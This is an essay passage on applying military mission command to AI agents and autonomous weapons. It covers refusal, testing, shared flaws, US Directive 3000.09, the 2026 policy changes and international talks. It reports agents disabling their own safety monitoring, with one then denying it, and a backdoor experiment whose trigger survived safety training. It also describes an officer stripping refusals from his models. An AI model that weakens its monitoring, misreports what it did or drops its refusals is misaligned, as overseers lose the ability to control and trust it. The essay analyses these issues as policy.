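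The political scientist Kenneth Payne raised a related problem in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (2015). Leaders often discover what they want, and how much they will sacrifice for it, only as events unfold, so a statement of intent written beforehand may not cover everything a fast machine could do. Human subordinates face the same gap, but one who has served under a general for a year can often guess how he would react to unexpected news. Current language models handle vague instructions far better than the software of 2015 did. This weakens Payne's objection when the general knows what he wants, but not when he has yet to decide.

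### Refusal, punishment and responsibility

Military law generally expects soldiers to refuse a clearly unlawful order. An AI model can have a version of this control, since developers train many commercial models to refuse some requests, but whoever controls the model can remove it. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, explains how he removes the refusals from the models he uses. As a hobby, he runs dozens of AI agents, which are models with the tools and memory to plan and carry out tasks, to find underpriced computer hardware. He removes the refusals because he thinks vendors added them to limit their own liability or to satisfy a foreign government.

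Nichols wants the armed forces to do the same, then retrain the models on the law of war and have officials certify them. A model prepared this way might well refuse to attack a hospital. But a commander who dislikes the refusal could have engineers retrain the model to comply, which he cannot do with a lieutenant.

The US government has been more concerned about refusals by AI companies. In early 2026 Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions". In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told agencies to make sure that no company could block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American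 forces depend on. An army has good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a weapon during a battle. But if the company cannot refuse and the model's refusals can be removed, only the humans in the chain of command can stop an unlawful order.

A ruler who fears a coup might welcome a weapon that cannot refuse his orders. Nichols says China's military is testing whether AI can replace commanders its leader no longer trusts. Saddam kept decisions away from his officers because he feared them, and the same fear could lead another ruler to give such decisions to machines. That ruler would still depend on the engineers who maintain the software, and they might be able to turn it against him.

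Punishment has no close equivalent for an AI agent. As Nichols notes, a commander can withdraw an agent that fails, but it has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind. Developers can retrain it, which may correct the fault without deterring anything. But fear and ambition have also harmed armies. Saddam's officers hid their losses because they feared execution, and Steinmetz apparently disobeyed Moltke partly because he resented a prince. A machine with no career to protect lacks those particular motives to misreport or disobey.

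Legal responsibility can stay with the humans. Nichols wants the commander to own every risk his agents take. Hepworth and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons create no gap in responsibility, because people make a chain of decisions before anyone deploys one. In an earlier chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher Kate Devitt (2023) sets a more demanding test for moral blame, which requires that a person was free and able to decide and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. A commander might therefore be legally responsible for a weapon's mistake without being morally to blame for it.

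Armed forces have accepted such excuses before, as in the inquiry into the Mosul strike of March 2017. If inquiries excuse a machine's errors in the same way, fear of blame will give commanders little reason to control the machine closely.

### Testing and confinement

Engineers can run the same software through the same battle thousands of times, changing one detail each time. Nobody can do this with an officer, because he would remember the earlier attempts. If a system passes a large number of independent tests without a failure, engineers can use a common statistical rule to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that its failure rate is below three divided by the number of tests. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate is probably below one in 1,000, and no army has that much evidence about any lieutenant.

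The figure holds only for situations like those in the tests, and AI performance varies in ways that are hard to predict. Nichols cites results from the research group METR for Claude Mythos Preview. In all six attempts, the model completed a robotics task that would take a human expert 30 hours, but it failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who can plan a brigade's attack can almost certainly read a map, whereas a model's success at a hard task is weaker evidence that it can do an easy one. Nichols therefore wants commanders to certify agents separately for each kind of task.

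The earlier counterattack example, in which the loss is the square of the miss distance, shows why this matters. Suppose an officer always aims 3 kilometres off, for a loss of 9. A machine aims 1 kilometre off in situations like those in its tests, but 15 kilometres off in strange ones. If 5 per cent of situations are strange, the machine's expected loss is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 225, or 12.2, so the officer is the better choice. The machine does better only if strange situations make up less than about 3.6 per cent of the total. That may be true for a ship's gun far out at sea, but it probably isn't for a drone over a city, and a clever enemy will create strange situations on purpose.

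Software can also confine a machine more firmly than an order confines a person. Moltke could only tell Steinmetz to keep off another army's roads, but an engineer can program a drone to turn back at a boundary or shut down after an hour. Like the coded locks on nuclear weapons, such a limit doesn't depend on the goodwill of whoever holds the weapon. But the designer must foresee the danger and describe it in terms the machine's sensors can measure. A rule against attacking anyone who is trying to surrender is much harder to program than a rule to stay east of a river.

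Limits written in ordinary language leave more room for error. OpenAI reported two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and in one case the agent falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

### Identical copies

Because software is easy to copy, AI systems can also all make the same mistake at once, a danger that armies of people face much less. Suppose 100 drones each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day. If their errors are independent, they make one mistake a day on average, and five or more on only about one day in 300. If they all run the same software and meet the same confusing object, the average is still one mistake a day, but all 100 mistakes happen on a single day in every 100. A commander might survive the political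 consequences of one mistake a day, but 100 in one afternoon might lose him the campaign or start a wider war.

An enemy who finds the confusing object can use it against every drone. The flaw might also be deliberate. Nichols points to an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to behave badly when a hidden trigger appeared, and the behaviour survived later safety training. Shared schooling can also lead people to make the same mistakes. The Prussian staff's praise of initiative, for example, encouraged generals to reject supporting roles. But those generals differed in temperament and experience, so they did not all make the same mistake at the same time.

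Nichols answers that identical copies are easier to repair, because engineers who find a flaw in one can fix it in all of them. That is true if they find the flaw before the enemy does and can reach the drones to update them. An army could also mix several models so that one trick would not fool them all, but it would have to test each one.

### Mission command as a framework for machines

Some officers think that mission command suits autonomous weapons despite these differences. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) applies the US Army's seven principles to these weapons and treats trust as the most important. It distinguishes weapons on a short tether, which work closely with a human, from weapons on a long tether, which may operate for long periods without oversight. The longer the tether, the more testing and training a commander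 needs before he can trust the weapon. The commander's orders then set how much freedom the weapon has, according to the risk he will accept.

This is sensible advice about when to grant latitude, but Michael's evidence that experience builds trust is weak. He cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of troops who direct air strikes. The troops thought drones were riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, though those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer drones. Those drones had human pilots on the ground, so the survey shows little about trust in software. Bunker's objection also remains, because by mutual trust Michael mostly means a commander's confidence in a machine, which is closer to the confidence an artillery officer has in his guns.

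Michael also expects that, with fewer of their own soldiers in danger, commanders using autonomous weapons will worry more about escalation and civilian deaths. In earlier wars, those risks often led political leaders to keep decisions for themselves, so saving soldiers' lives could result in tighter control of the weapons.

Nichols goes further than Michael and says commanders should treat AI agents as subordinates. He argues that an agent needs to run on hardware its unit controls, because one that depends on a distant data centre stops working when the link fails, which is when mission command matters most. He proposes giving about six officers an agentic unit each for a year. Each unit would include ten humans, among them a lawyer and an officer who certifies the software. They would start with intelligence and cyber operations, but he would "hold the line before kinetic force". His experience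 comes from buying computer parts with his own money, and he admits that it does not translate to a battle.

### Limits set in advance

Campaigners and diplomats have long asked for "meaningful human control" of weapons. Hepworth and colleagues define this as direct oversight of a system by a person who can step in. They think it fails in war because the enemy will attack the link between the person and the machine, and because waiting for a person gives up the machine's speed. They prefer "meaningful human command", in which the commander states an intent and sets limits, and the machine acts freely within them. Their first reason is strong where jamming is heavy, though Ukraine's fibre-optic drones show that an army can sometimes protect the link. The second is weaker when the target won't move during the delay.

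Devitt introduced the term earlier and gave it a more specific form. Patients can use advance care directives to tell doctors how to treat them if they later become unable to decide. She suggests that commanders write similar "advance control directives" for autonomous systems, after working with them in trials and simulations. The simulations would slow down fast systems, such as missile defences, so that people could examine each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as underwater drones that patrol for months. Commanders would do their careful thinking before the operation, when they had time.

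Eisenhower's advance instructions on nuclear weapons worked in a similar way, but a general still had to interpret them when a case didn't fit, as a doctor does with a patient's directive. An autonomous weapon would have to interpret its directive alone, while an enemy tries to create cases its author never considered. Devitt accepts that it is an open question whether such systems can be predictable enough. Her proposal is therefore most convincing for weapons with narrow tasks, where fewer surprises are possible.

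### Whether AI will centralise command

Simonetti and Tripodi doubt that mission command will survive automation. If software gathers reports from every unit and recommends a move for each, a general can direct a whole battle from one screen and has less reason to ask a captain what he thinks. This lowers V in the earlier illustration, so decisions should move up the chain of command.

Payne, by contrast, expects decisions to move down to the machine on the spot, because machines will act too fast for senior commanders to manage. He also doubts that generals micromanage as much as their subordinates complain they do, because a general's attention is limited. But software that sorts incoming reports for a general would ease that limit, which strengthens Simonetti and Tripodi's case.

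Both predictions could come true at once, as Hill and Niemi expected, if machines make the fastest choices and senior officers make the rest. An army could then give machines wide latitude and its junior officers less than they have now, and it would be misleading to call that mission command.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but never defines them. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator.

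The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone with terminal guidance usually fits this definition. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a drone that hunts for any tank of that model is autonomous.

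Autonomous weapons need a senior review unless an exemption applies. The Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. Before troops receive it, the acquisition chief takes the research chief's place and the three officials decide again. They check, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A large enough change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

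- semi-autonomous weapons;
- the supervised defences of bases and crewed ships or vehicles mentioned earlier, if they select objects and not people as targets;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by attacking only objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", which is when the pressure to delegate is greatest.

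The public cannot tell how well the review works. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has since disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised text an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. A former official whose office rewrote the directive gave a different view in War on the Rocks. He recalled that many people in the Pentagon had wrongly believed the old version banned autonomous weapons, and said the war in Ukraine had shown how useful such weapons could be when jamming cuts the link to an operator.

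### The rewrite ordered in 2026

President Trump's June memorandum told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The new version must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The deadline was 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for AI.

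In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied troops if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. With a machine, testing is the best substitute for the trust that officers build up over years. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, according to Liang.

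A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would put the review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by rewriting its own directive. The bill would also spell out more of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses, which would help investigators find errors shared by many copies of a system. The draft bans using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but otherwise urges the Pentagon to use autonomous systems as much as it can. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon.

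Written rules do not guarantee compliance. In October a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Hegseth wants to bring operators and manufacturers together and to move decisions and money closer to front-line units (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

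The team's plan of 30 November calls for the Pentagon to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin limited operations by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the plan, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

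These announcements delegate authority to people, putting scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer and promising front-line units more say over what they buy. They do not settle how much a drone may decide for itself, but the command could still affect that. It will have its own budget requests and career paths, and officers whose careers depend on autonomous weapons will probably argue for using them more widely.

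### Talks at the United Nations and with China

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years in a group of experts under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Hepworth and colleagues note that the group now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". The new phrase is easier for governments to accept because it lets each of them decide how much control a situation needs, as "appropriate" does in the American directive.

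Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for firmer limits, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and effective supervision of the rest, with time to intervene and switch them off. Most countries favour more talks. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But the expert group works by consensus, so a single government that relies on such weapons can block a text.

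Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would extend Biden and Xi's Lima promise about nuclear weapons to every kind of force. But Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this commitment. The commitment would also allow an officer to spend just 20 seconds on each name from a computer's list, since that officer would still count as involved.
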